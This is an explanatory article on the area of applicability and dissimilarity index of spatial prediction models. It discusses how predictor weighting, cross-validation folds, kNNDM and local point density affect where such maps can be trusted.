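The DI of a site can change a lot with the modeller's choices, even when the site and the training sites stay the same. The table gives the DI of the hot site and the wet site under several such choices, some of which a modeller might make unknowingly.

| Choice | DI of hot site | DI of wet site |
|---|---|---|
| Importances 1.5 for temperature, 2 for rainfall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
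| No weights | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Another model, with importances 2 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Importances rescaled so that the lowest is 0 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Temperature included twice, copies share the importance | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| Temperature included twice, each copy with full importance | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Logarithm of rainfall | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The index differs between models partly by design, because the AOA is defined for a model, not for a data set. If one model relies on temperature and another on rainfall, they may well fail in different places. But two models with the same cross-validated error can also have quite different maps of where to trust them.

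The method for scoring importance also affects the distance. In the fourth row, the scores are stretched to run from 0 to 100, which is a common convention. This gives temperature a weight of zero, so it drops out of the distance and a site at 25 °C looks identical to one at 15 °C. *R/trainDI.R* avoids this by using unscaled scores, but a modeller who supplies weights by hand could easily use scaled ones.

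Some modellers don't use permutation to weight the predictors. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) computes the DI for the Carpathian Mountains on a 100-metre grid, with weights from XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. Each predictor's weight is its gain, which is how much the splits on that predictor improve the model's fit. Because gain is measured on the training data, a predictor that helps the model fit noise can get a high weight. Meyer and Pebesma regard the disagreement between importance measures as a general problem of machine learning, and recommend the measure considered most accurate for the algorithm being used.

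Correlated predictors can distort the DI in two opposite ways. They are common in environmental data. For example, the 19 climate variables in the simulation of Europe include both the maximum temperature of the warmest month and the mean temperature of the warmest quarter. In the extreme case, the four-site data would contain the temperature column twice, and a linear model might split its coefficient evenly between the copies. Importance grows with the square of the coefficient, so each copy would get a quarter of the original score, and together they would count for much less than the single column did. The DI of the hot site would fall from 0.75 to 0.35, although the model would still depend on temperature exactly as before.

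The opposite happens if the score is calculated for each predictor by itself, for instance from how well temperature alone would predict the response. Both copies then receive the full weight, so temperature counts twice in the sum of squares and the hot site ends up farther from the training data than the wet one. This can happen in CAST because it gets its scores from the modelling package caret, which uses such scores for models that have no importance measure of their own. Random forests will usually fall somewhere between the two cases, depending on how often the trees split on one copy rather than the other.

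The importances come from the same limited data as the model. Suppose the soils at nearly all training sites contain hardly any salt. Salinity then explains little of the response, and its importance might be only 0.01. A new site 50 standard deviations saltier than average, but otherwise identical to training site D, would be only about 0.5 away from D, giving a DI of about 0.13. The low weight correctly reflects that the model barely uses salinity, but that much salt could still affect nematodes or trees.

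Experts could set the weights instead. Meyer and Pebesma suggest this for the start of a project, before a model exists, when researchers want to choose sampling sites that fill gaps in predictor space. Once there is a model, researchers can also see how a proposed sample would change the AOA without retraining the model, since the index uses it only for the weights.

### Categories and logarithms

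Distances can only be calculated from numbers, so categorical predictors such as land cover are usually replaced with dummy variables, one column per category, with a 1 if the site belongs to it and a 0 otherwise. Meyer and Pebesma create the dummies before standardising, which has the odd effect of moving rare categories further from the others. Suppose 50% of training sites are forest, 49% grassland and 1% wetland. The wetland column is almost all zeros, so its standard deviation is only 0.1, and standardising turns the step from 0 to 1 into a step of 10. If each dummy variable has an importance of 1, a forest site is 2.8 away from an otherwise identical grassland site but 10.2 away from an otherwise identical wetland site.

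In *R/trainDI.R*, every dummy variable inherits the full importance of the original predictor, and the program prints a warning that its support for categories is unfinished. *Area of Applicability*, the code for new data in an older CAST version, assigns 0 in every dummy column to a site whose category never occurs in the training data. A desert site is then 2.0 away from an otherwise identical forest site, which is closer than grassland is to forest, so an unknown land cover raises the index less than a switch between the two most common ones.

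Numerical predictors raise a similar question of scale. A modeller might use the logarithm of rainfall instead of rainfall itself. This hardly affects a random forest, because its trees split the data by whether a value is above or below a threshold, and taking logarithms keeps the order of the sites. (The thresholds can shift a little between neighbouring training values.) But the logarithm changes distances. Rainfall doubles from 400 to 800 millimetres but grows by only half from 800 to 1,200, so on the logarithmic scale the wet site moves closer to the training data and its DI falls from 1.0 to 0.58. The DI of a dry site at 15 °C and 200 millimetres rises from 0.5 to 1.0. Meyer and Pebesma list this among the open issues of their method. The better scale is the one on which equal steps change the response by similar amounts, but a modeller who uses a random forest has usually had no reason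 to think about that.

### Software and computing cost

The main implementation is CAST, a package for the R programming language. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) presents it together with tools for cross-validation and predictor selection. CAST reads the training data, folds and importances from a model trained with caret. For models from other packages, the user supplies them by hand. If CAST finds no usable importances, it sets all weights to 1 and prints a note, so a user who overlooks the note may not realize that the index is unweighted.

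The current manual, by Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2026), in *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models*, also offers the Mahalanobis distance, which would stop duplicated predictors from counting twice. The manual cautions that only the Euclidean distance has been through testing and that the Mahalanobis distance takes considerably longer. There is another catch, at least in the 2024 code. The program applies the weights first and then calculates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the weighted data. If $W$ is the diagonal matrix of weights and $\delta$ the difference between two standardised points, the squared distance is

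$$(W\delta)^{T}(W\Sigma W)^{-1}(W\delta)=\delta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

provided that no weight is zero and $\Sigma$ has an inverse. The weights cancel. In the four-site example, both new sites return to 0.88, as if the model had no preference between temperature and rainfall.

A second R package, waywiser, works with any modelling software. It accepts importance scores from any method, but the user has to provide one for every predictor (Mahoney 2023, *waywiser*). Categories must already be dummy variables, each with its own score, and nothing in the method is specific to maps (rOpenSci, *ww area of applicability*). The two packages give slightly different results with cross-validation. CAST standardises all training points together and uses a single $\bar d$. Mahoney objects that the held-out points then help to set the scale for measuring their own distance, so waywiser standardises and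 computes $\bar d$ separately for each fold, without the held-out points. For new points it uses the average of the folds' $\bar d$ values. The resulting threshold is slightly higher than CAST's.

In Python, nanophyto's *Area of Applicability* weights predictors by permutation importance by default and lets the user choose another distance metric or turn the weights off.

On large maps, nearly all the computing time goes into comparing new points with training points. For the nematode map, comparing the 1,876 training squares with each other requires about 1.8 million distances. Comparing the map's 209 million pixels with every training square would require about 390 billion, each calculated across 73 predictors. CAST makes all these comparisons by default, though the user can select a different search algorithm.

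The DI of a pixel depends on the training data but not on any other pixel, so the calculation is easy to divide. *Improve computation time of CAST methods* recommends calculating the training distances and the threshold once, saving them, and then processing the map in tiles on several processor cores. For very large maps, the tiles can stay on disk until they are processed, so the whole map never has to fit in memory.

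## How cross-validation sets the boundary

The dissimilarity index (DI) ranks new points by how far they lie from the training data, but it has no natural cut-off, so Meyer and Pebesma derive one from cross-validation. In each round, the model predicts the held-out points from training points some distance away, and the cross-validated error is an average over predictions at those distances. This error doesn't show how well the model predicts new points that lie farther from the training data than the held-out points did. The boundary of the area of applicability (AOA) is therefore roughly the greatest distance that cross-validation has tested.

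### The threshold

Every training point $i$ gets a DI of its own, measured to the nearest training point outside its fold:

$$\mathrm{DI}_i=\frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_{l\,\notin\,F(i)} d(i,l),$$

where $F(i)$ is the fold that contains $i$ and $\bar d$ is the mean distance between training points, as before. The search skips the point's own fold because the model that predicted the point did not have that fold for training.

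The largest of these values would be a risky threshold, since one odd training point with no near neighbours could set the boundary for a whole map. Meyer and Pebesma first discard outliers by the convention of box plots. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the training DIs, the threshold is

$$T=\max\{\mathrm{DI}_i:\ \mathrm{DI}_i\le Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\},$$

which is where the upper whisker of a box plot ends. A new point is inside the AOA if its DI is no higher than $T$.

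Suppose nine training points have DIs of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. The quartiles are 0.20 and 0.40, so anything above 0.70 is an outlier. That removes the 0.90 and leaves a threshold of 0.60. (Meyer and Pebesma's wording is loose here. They describe the threshold as the maximum without outliers, but in one sentence they equate the whisker with the outlier limit, 0.70 in this case. A new point with a DI of 0.65 would be outside on the first reading and inside on the second. With hundreds of training points the two values are usually close.)

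Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training DIs, which is about 0.78 for the nine points. The published paper uses the whisker instead. In their simulation of Europe with 50 random training points, the threshold was 0.59 under the old rule and 0.64 under the new one, but the RMSE inside the AOA was 0.07 under both.

In the example with four training sites, leave-one-out cross-validation makes every site its own fold. Each site's nearest neighbour is then the one that differs only in temperature, at a distance of 3. The mean distance between training sites is 4, so all four have a DI of 0.75. There are no outliers, so the threshold is also 0.75. The hot site, with a DI of 0.75, is just inside the area of applicability, while the wet site, with a DI of 1.0, is outside it.

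If the two sites with 400 millimetres of rain instead form one fold and the two with 800 millimetres form the other, each site's nearest neighbour outside its fold differs in rainfall and is 4 away. The threshold rises to 1.0, which puts both new sites inside the area of applicability. The training data and the new sites are the same as before, but cross-validation now tests whether the model can predict wetter sites from drier ones and drier sites from wetter ones. Those predictions span a distance as large as the one from training site D to the wet site.

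The hot site is also inside the boundary, although these folds never test prediction across a difference in temperature, because every held-out site has a training site with the same temperature. The threshold is the same in every direction of predictor space, so a hard test along one predictor extends the boundary along all of them. The threshold also treats gaps between training points the same as the space beyond them, even though a model that predicts well across a gap of a certain width may fail at the same distance beyond the last training point.

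Repeated measurements can shrink the AOA. If a second team samples each of the four sites again and finds the same conditions, every training point has an exact copy. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, all training DIs then drop to 0, so the threshold is 0 and the AOA includes only exact matches to the training points. Keeping each site and its copy in the same fold restores the original boundary.

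### A small error for a small area

Real samples often come in tight clusters of nearly identical points. To see how this affects the AOA, Meyer and Pebesma placed 10 training points around each of 50 locations in Europe, 500 in total, and trained a model to predict a simulated response between 0 and 1. They cross-validated the model twice, once with random folds and once holding out whole clusters, and derived a separate AOA from each.

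| Folds | Cross-validated RMSE | True RMSE inside the AOA | AOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | 0.022 | small, excludes most of Europe |
| Whole clusters | 0.036 | 0.046 | considerably larger |

With random folds, nearly every held-out point still has a neighbour from its own cluster in the training data, which keeps both the threshold and the error low. Holding out the whole cluster removes those neighbours, so both rise.

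The two results are compatible. Random folds give an RMSE of 0.019 for places very similar to a sampled cluster, and clustered folds give a higher RMSE of 0.036 for many more places. The clustered figure applies to a larger area because it comes from predictions made at larger distances from the training data. The error and the threshold have to come from the same folds, so a modeller cannot claim the 0.019 from random folds for the larger area from clustered ones.

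Meyer and Pebesma call random folds inappropriate in this case because the purpose was to map all of Europe. Someone who uses them by mistake gets an error estimate that is too low, but the AOA also leaves most of the map blank, which is at least a hint that something is wrong.

In both rows, the true error is higher than the cross-validated one, by about 16% with random folds and 28% with whole clusters. Meyer and Pebesma describe the figures as comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that the threshold caps the distances inside the AOA but does not make them as small, on average, as those in cross-validation.

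Suppose that a model's RMSE is 100 at DIs below 0.3 and 300 at DIs from 0.3 to the threshold. If 90% of the held-out points are in the lower range, the cross-validated RMSE is

$$\sqrt{0.9\times 100^2+0.1\times 300^2}\approx 134.$$

If the pixels inside the AOA are split evenly between the two ranges, their RMSE is about 224. This is two-thirds higher than the cross-validated error that is supposed to apply there, even though no pixel exceeds the threshold. The cross-validated error applies on average only if the whole distribution of distances is the same in cross-validation as in prediction. Whether they match depends on how the modeller chooses the folds.

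### The dispute over folds

Ecologists and statisticians have long disagreed about how to choose folds for maps. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) recommend holding out blocks, such as whole regions or periods, whenever nearby observations tend to be alike. One of their examples is a lizard that spread through a chain of islands from a single source. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations because of this history, and they also have similar climates. A model can therefore predict the populations from climate even if climate has no effect on the lizard. Random folds would not expose this, because each test island has neighbours in the training data.

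Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central African forests to estimate the biomass of about 60,000 one-square-kilometre pixels. They then trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. The R² was 0.53 with random folds but fell to 0.14 when they held out each of 44 spatial clusters in turn. The RMSE with spatial clusters was 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 from always predicting the mean.

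Ploton and colleagues also held out single pixels and removed all training pixels within a chosen radius of each one. The R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a 50-kilometre buffer, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. A random forest trained only on the pixels' coordinates performed about as well at every radius. When they used the same satellite, climate and terrain data to predict where a pixel was, they could locate it to within about 25 kilometres. So the biomass model probably inferred each pixel's location from these data and returned the biomass of nearby training pixels.

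*Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) reports a similar result for a plant and a migratory fish. It compares scores from several kinds of folds with scores on test data from a later period. Random folds overstated the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) by up to 0.16. Spatial blocks as wide as the distance over which the data were correlated removed most of this bias.

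Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject this approach. They argue that a map's accuracy is an average over all its pixels, including the many close to a training point. Spatial folds leave these easy-to-predict pixels out of the test. The sound method is to draw a new random sample of pixels, with a known chance of selection for each, and measure the response there. Some of these test pixels will be next to a training point, but this is not a flaw because the sample contains them in the same proportion as the map.

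They tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. Five hundred times, they drew 500 training pixels, trained a random forest and compared each estimate of the RMSE with the actual RMSE. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training pixels were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated the error when the pixels were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error, and the one that left out all training data within 350 kilometres of the test pixel did so severely for every sampling pattern.

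The two camps agree on that last point, and samples for global maps are usually clustered. Roberts and colleagues had also warned of the opposite error. Blocks can remove entire climates from the training data, so that the model has to extrapolate in cross-validation even if the final map requires no extrapolation. Wadoux and colleagues see this as a paradox with no proper solution, because a test point cannot be both far enough from the training data to be independent and close enough to avoid extrapolation.

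The AOA can correct for optimistic folds by shrinking the area, but it can't always correct for pessimistic ones. Those folds only raise the threshold, and if the map has no distant pixels to add, its stated error would still be too high.

### Matching the folds to the map

One solution is to make cross-validation as difficult as the actual prediction task instead of aiming for independence. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024) do this with geographic distances in *kNNDM CV*. They calculate the distance from every map pixel to the nearest training point, then look for folds in which the distances from held-out points to the remaining training points have the same distribution.

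They had introduced the idea in 2022 as nearest-neighbour distance matching (NNDM), which holds out one point at a time and removes some of its neighbours. That requires one model per training point and becomes very slow for large data sets. The newer version, kNNDM, uses ordinary folds and works as follows:

1. Test whether the training points are closer to each other than the map's pixels are to the training points. If they aren't, use random folds.
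2. Otherwise, group the training points by location into clusters, and repeat this with up to 100 different numbers of clusters.
3. Merge each set of clusters into the desired number of folds, usually ten.
4. Keep the folds whose distances match those of the map most closely.

The measure of the match is the Wasserstein statistic,

$$W=\int_0^\infty \left|G_{\text{cv}}(r)-G_{\text{map}}(r)\right|dr,$$

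where $G_{\text{cv}}(r)$ is the share of held-out points with a training point within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ is the same share for the pixels of the map. If every held-out point is 10 kilometres from the training data and every pixel is 50 kilometres away, $W$ is 40 kilometres.

In a simulation on the Iberian Peninsula, kNNDM gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five sampling patterns, which ranged from regular to strongly clustered. The estimates were better when the match was closer, and $W$ explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was off. For 4,000 clustered points, assigning the folds and training the models took 1.2 minutes with kNNDM and 4.8 days with NNDM. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, $W$ explained only 28% of the variation, and kNNDM underestimated the error for strongly clustered samples.

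Sometimes no choice of folds can match the distances in a map, for example when the nearest sample to a region is 2,000 kilometres away but all the samples lie within 500 kilometres of each other. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting the map to the AOA when a good match is impossible. kNNDM then adjusts the error to the distances that the data can reproduce, and the AOA removes areas that are too unfamiliar. The two methods are not fully consistent, because kNNDM measures distance on the ground and the DI measures it in predictor space. A version of kNNDM for predictor space exists but was still experimental in 2024.

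The approach has spread beyond its inventors. The software package blockCV, which many ecologists use to create spatial blocks, now also offers nearest-neighbour distance matching, according to Valavi's *Package 'blockCV'*.

In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues extended the Amazon experiment of Wadoux and colleagues to four sampling designs. The training points were spread at random, missing from some areas, clustered, or confined to a region separate from the one to be mapped. For each design, they repeated the simulation 100 times and compared the error estimates from random folds, spatial blocks and kNNDM with the true error. Random folds worked for random samples but were mostly too optimistic for the other designs. Spatial blocks were too pessimistic except when the model had to predict a separate region. kNNDM was the only method that was reliable across the first three designs,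 and no method was reliable for the separate region.

They then repeated the comparison using only pixels inside the AOA, and the cross-validated error came closer to the true error. As in the earlier simulation of Europe, random folds produced a much smaller AOA than the other methods. This is the most direct evidence so far that the AOA and the choice of folds complement each other, but it comes from the group that developed both methods and from a single landscape with one type of model.

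### Weighting the errors instead

Distance is only one way in which a sample can misrepresent a map. Air-quality stations, for instance, are mostly in cities, where pollution varies more than in the countryside. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, correct for both problems by weighting the held-out errors. In ordinary cross-validation every error counts the same. Their target-weighted cross-validation uses

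$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}=\sum_{i}w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss at held-out point $i$. They sort the held-out points into classes by distance to the nearest training point and by the values of the predictors. Then they adjust the weights until each class has the same share of the total weight as it has of the map's pixels.

In the earlier example, 10% of the held-out points but 50% of the pixels were in the upper range of DIs. Each of those points would count five times as much as in a plain average, and the estimate would rise from 134 to the correct 224. (Brenning and Suesse use distance on the ground, not the DI, but the arithmetic is the same.)

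Weighting can only use distances that occur among the held-out points. To produce a wide range of distances, Brenning and Suesse hold out one point at a time and remove the training points within a varying radius of it.

One simulation study used 200 training points that were random, clustered or concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient, and repeated each arrangement 100 times. Its weighting method gave nearly unbiased error estimates for all three arrangements, as did a related method that estimates the weights statistically. Matching distances with kNNDM removed the bias for clustered points but not for points concentrated at one end of the gradient, because the distances can match while the environments differ.

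They also applied the method to a map of nitrogen dioxide in Germany with 503 stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. The weighted RMSE was typically 15 to 35% lower than the other estimates, since most of the map is countryside, where the pollution is easier to predict. So a biased sample can also make a map look worse than it is. However, no one knows the true error of this map, and the estimate depends heavily on a few rural stations. The weights are so unequal that the 503 stations are about as informative as 63 equally weighted ones.

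Weighting changes the error estimate but not the boundary. If a type of landscape has no stations, there is no error to weight. Brenning and Suesse state that their method requires sufficient overlap between the held-out points and the map. They do not measure how far a pixel lies from the training data in predictor space, but they suggest adding this in future work.

### What supports the whisker rule

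Better folds improve the training DIs, but the modeller still has to turn them into one threshold. Meyer and Pebesma give no theoretical argument for ending the AOA at the whisker. Their best-documented choice is the 95th percentile, which they later abandoned. For the 2020 preprint, they compared six percentiles, from the 25th to the 100th, in 972 simulations. With the 95th, the cross-validated RMSE differed from the true RMSE inside the AOA by only 0.002 on average. They recommended it "with reservations" because all the simulations had a similar design. In the published paper, they report good agreement for the whisker in the same simulations.

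If new points come from the same distribution as the training points, and the modeller computes the training DIs by leaving out one point at a time, about 5% of the new points will exceed the 95th percentile of the training DIs. The share that exceeds the upper whisker of the box plot depends on how the DIs are distributed. It is about 0.3% for a normal distribution, 4.8% for an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, and zero for a uniform distribution.

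The whisker's advantage is that extreme training points hardly affect it. If the highest of the nine DIs above were 3.00 instead of 0.90, the threshold would stay at 0.60, while the 95th percentile would rise from 0.78 to 2.04.

The whisker can also change abruptly. Suppose 80% of the training points are in dense groups with a DI of 0.05, and the other 20% are isolated with a DI of 0.60. Both quartiles are 0.05, so every isolated point is an outlier and the threshold is 0.05. If 30% of the points are isolated instead, the upper quartile rises to 0.60, no point is an outlier, and the threshold is 0.60. A few more isolated samples can therefore make the threshold twelve times as large, whereas the 95th percentile is 0.60 in both cases. Mixtures of dense and isolated samples are common in environmental data, so modellers who use random folds would benefit from checking the distribution of their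 training DIs before accepting the threshold.

Neither rule guarantees anything about prediction error. The 5% rate is the share of familiar points that fall outside the boundary, and it holds only when new points resemble the training data, which is when a boundary is least needed. How quickly predictions get worse with distance depends on how abruptly the response changes, so a model may still be accurate at twice the threshold or may fail well inside it. Cross-validation produces an error and a DI for every held-out point, but the whisker rule uses only the DI.

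## From a boundary to an expected error

The boundary of the area of applicability (AOA) divides places into two classes, but places in the same class can differ a great deal. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulation with 50 random training points, the threshold was a dissimilarity index (DI) of 0.64. A pixel with a DI of 0.63 therefore gets the same label as one that matches a training site exactly, and a different label from one with a DI of 0.65.

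People also use maps for different purposes. A field team that wants a rough idea of where nematodes are abundant can tolerate errors that would be too large for calculating how much carbon the soil releases. Meyer and Pebesma argue that no single AOA can suit every user, and propose estimating the error at each place from its DI.

### Fitting the curve

Cross-validation already gives every held-out point a DI and a prediction error. Meyer and Pebesma sort these points by DI and calculate the RMSE of the first ten. They then move this ten-point window along one point at a time, recalculating the RMSE at each step, and fit a smooth curve through the results, constrained to rise with DI. The expected error at a new place is the curve's value at that place's DI.

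The nine training points from the threshold example can illustrate this. The point with a DI of 0.90 was an outlier and drops out. Suppose that the model missed the other eight by 40, 100, 60, 150, 90, 120, 300 and 240 nematodes, in order of DI. With a window of three points instead of ten, the calculation is:

| DIs in the window | Misses | Average DI | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 40, 100, 60 | 0.15 | 71 |
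| 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 100, 60, 150 | 0.20 | 110 |
| 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 | 60, 150, 90 | 0.23 | 107 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 | 150, 90, 120 | 0.27 | 122 |
| 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 | 90, 120, 300 | 0.32 | 194 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 120, 300, 240 | 0.43 | 232 |

The RMSE of all eight points together is 161. The curve instead gives about 70 for the most familiar places and more than 230 for the least familiar ones. Because the curve can't fall, it smooths over the small dip from 110 to 107. A user who needs an RMSE below 125 would keep only the places with a DI of up to about 0.27. The CAST software tutorial *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models* uses the curve this way to limit a map to the part with the required performance. The same procedure works for other measures, such as the share of correct classifications.

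A wider window gives steadier RMSE values but blurs the differences between near and far points. If the errors are normally distributed, the RMSE of five points typically differs from its true value by about 31%, and the RMSE of ten points by about 22%. The CAST function that fits the curve, *errorProfiles*, uses five points by default (Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, CAST manual).

The condition that the curve can only rise is an assumption, and it can be wrong in a particular case. Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint gives an example with one predictor, whose training data end at 1.7. Beyond that value the DI rises steadily, but the random forest's error does not keep rising where the true response bends back towards the forest's flat prediction. Meyer and Pebesma still treat the region as highly uncertain, because the model has no data there and could be accurate only by chance.

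### Extending the curve to larger distances

A single cross-validation provides errors only for the distances that occur between its folds. To cover more distances, Meyer and Pebesma repeat the cross-validation with folds of very different sizes. They use k-means to divide the training points into a chosen number of clusters around central values in predictor space, and then hold out one cluster at a time.

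With three clusters, the model has to predict a large part of the data after training on quite different conditions. With as many clusters as points, only one point is held out at a time, and the distances to the training data are as short as possible. Meyer and Pebesma use ten different numbers of clusters across this range, retrain the model for each and pool all the held-out predictions. Every training point then contributes ten errors, often at different DIs.

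They tried this on their clustered example with 500 training points. With one cross-validation, the curve ended at the AOA threshold, a DI of 0.50, and fitted the RMSEs from the windows with an R² of 0.82. With ten, the curve extended to a DI of 0.79, and the R² was almost the same, at 0.83.

Extending the curve enlarges the AOA, because the software raises the threshold to the new maximum. A user can then accept places that the original boundary excluded, but with a higher expected error.

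Repeated cross-validation takes about 2,500 training runs if the ten numbers of clusters are evenly spaced between 3 and 500, while ordinary ten-fold cross-validation takes 10. Meyer and Pebesma recommend the repeated version if computing time allows.

The curve also calls for some caution at large distances. When a third of the data is held out, the model trains on only the remaining two-thirds, so part of the error comes from having less data and not from the distance. Like the threshold, the curve treats gaps between clusters the same as the space beyond them. It ends at the largest distance that the training data can reproduce.

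### Why the curve says little about a single place

The DI predicts errors less well than an R² of 0.82 suggests. When Meyer and Pebesma compared the expected error inside the AOA with the true error in all 972 of their simulations, the average R² was only 0.21.

The 0.82 measures how closely the curve follows the RMSEs from the windows, while the 0.21 measures how well the finished map of expected errors matches the true errors across Europe. The RMSEs are easier to fit because each averages over ten points, which removes most of the variation between individual errors. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten points, so their RMSEs change slowly and a smooth curve can follow them easily. Each simulation also had only 25 to 100 training points, far fewer than the 500 in the clustered example, which left less data for fitting a curve.

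Even a perfect curve would get a fairly low score on individual errors. Suppose that half of a map's pixels have normally distributed errors with an RMSE of 100, the other half have an RMSE of 300, and the curve gives exactly these values. Many pixels in the worse half will still have small misses by chance. The expected error then explains only 26% of the variation in the absolute errors. In general, if $c$ is the standard deviation of the expected errors across the map divided by their mean, a perfect curve has

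$$R^2=\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\,c^2}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}+c^2},$$

which can never exceed 0.64. An R² of 0.21 corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.42. So the low score does not prove that the curves were bad, although it doesn't show that they were good either. To find out, one would have to compare each simulation's score with the best score possible in that simulation.

Results from real data are also modest. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates how much trade passes through ports from satellite data, and uses the DI to judge how accurate the estimate is for each port. Over 60 random splits of the American ports into halves, the rank correlation between the DI and the held-out error averaged 0.25, where 1 would mean the DI ranks the ports perfectly by error and 0 that it doesn't help. The correlation was positive in 56 of the 60 splits, so the relationship is probably real, though weak.

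The same model then estimates trade at 35 Russian ports, for which there are no official statistics. None of them has a DI above the highest value among the American ports, but 33 are in the top quarter of the range. Their expected error therefore depends mostly on the American ports that were least like the others.

A map of expected errors is best read as describing groups of places. If the curve is right, places with an expected error of 200 will together have an RMSE of about 200, but the prediction for any one of them may be nearly perfect or off by 500. The curve also rises more steeply for some models than for others. Meyer and Pebesma doubt that a universal formula relates distance to error, and they expect the relationship to be weaker where the predictors explain little of the response, because distance is then a minor source of error.

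### The problem of the isolated point

Some of the variation among places with the same DI arises because they differ in how many similar training points they have, which the DI ignores. A single data point can therefore make a model count as applicable to a whole environment, as Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing the area of applicability of spatial prediction models*.

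One training point is weak evidence, because its response may be unusual. Suppose sites with the same predictor values differ in nematode abundance, with a standard deviation of 200. A prediction based on one such site will typically miss the average for those conditions by 200, while the average of eight sites will typically miss it by 200/√8, or about 71.

Meyer and Pebesma listed this problem among the open issues of their method. They suggested using the distances to several neighbours or the local density of the training data, as some chemists do. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks pixels by their mean distance to the five nearest training pixels. However, it uses only the single nearest neighbour and the usual threshold to report what share of a map is inside the AOA.

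Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, count neighbours instead. Their local point density (LPD) is the number of training points within the AOA threshold $T$ of the new point $k$:

$$\mathrm{LPD}_k=\#\left\{\,i:\ \frac{d(k,i)}{\bar d}\le T\,\right\}.$$

An LPD of 0 means the place is outside the AOA, and any higher value means it is inside. Schumacher and colleagues prefer this simple count to a kernel density estimate, which they consider impractical with many predictors because of the computing time and memory it needs.

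In the example with four training sites, leave-one-out cross-validation gave a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to a weighted distance of 3. The table shows the DI and the LPD for four new sites.

| New site | DI | LPD |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the training data (10 °C, 600 mm) | 0.625 | 4 |
| Same conditions as training site D (15 °C, 800 mm) | 0 | 2 |
| Hot site (25 °C, 800 mm) | 0.75 | 1 |
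| Wet site (15 °C, 1,200 mm) | 1.00 | 0 |

The centre and the hot site have fairly similar DIs, but the centre has all four training sites within reach and the hot site has only one. The LPD also ranks the centre above the site that matches D exactly, while the DI ranks the exact match first. Which ranking is better depends on the response. Four moderately similar sites may be worth more than one identical site if nematode counts are very noisy, but the identical site is the better guide if the counts follow temperature and rainfall closely. Schumacher and colleagues similarly note that a single training point can be enough where there is little noise and the response changes slowly.

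### How well the count predicts errors

To compare the two measures, Schumacher and colleagues simulated a response across Europe from climate data, much as Meyer and Pebesma had done. They drew two samples of 100 training points, one at random and one in 10 clusters of 10, and trained a random forest on each. For cross-validation they used kNNDM, which matches the distances between folds to those on the map. They then fitted one error curve to the DI and another to the LPD, and compared both with the true RMSE of the 82,405 pixels, again in windows. The table combines their results for the two samples.

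| | Random sample | Clustered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated RMSE | 0.054 | 0.105 |
| True RMSE, all of Europe | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| True RMSE inside the AOA | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| AOA threshold | 0.411 | 0.771 |
| Average LPD of the pixels | 18 | 31 |
| R² of the DI curve with the true RMSE | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| R² of the LPD curve with the true RMSE | 0.74 | 0.71 |

For the random sample, about 90% of Europe was inside the AOA. Cross-validation underestimated the error for the whole map by almost half because of the remaining 10% of pixels, where the figures in the table imply an RMSE of about 0.29. Inside the AOA, the true error was 19% lower than the cross-validated error for the random sample and 26% lower for the clustered sample. In Meyer and Pebesma's clustered example, the true error was higher, so cross-validation can overestimate or underestimate the error even inside the AOA.

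The average again hid large differences. Pixels inside the AOA with few similar training points had errors above the cross-validated RMSE, while those with many had errors well below it. The LPD curve tracked these differences better than the DI curve, especially for the clustered sample, where the DI curve underestimated the error at high DIs. But the LPD curve greatly overestimated the error in some parts of the map for the clustered sample.

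These results favour the LPD, but they come from one simulated response and one sample of each kind, so the size of the advantage could be partly chance. The R² values also describe averages over windows, like Meyer and Pebesma's 0.82, rather than errors at single pixels. In the published review of *Estimation of local training data point densities* (2025), an anonymous referee objected that the study compares the LPD only with the DI and does not relate it to established methods such as kriging, which interpolates between measurements and calculates an uncertainty for each location. In the *Author's Response*, Schumacher and colleagues reply that such a comparison would not be very helpful because the methods make different assumptions. They added a discussion of kriging but did not test the LPD against it.

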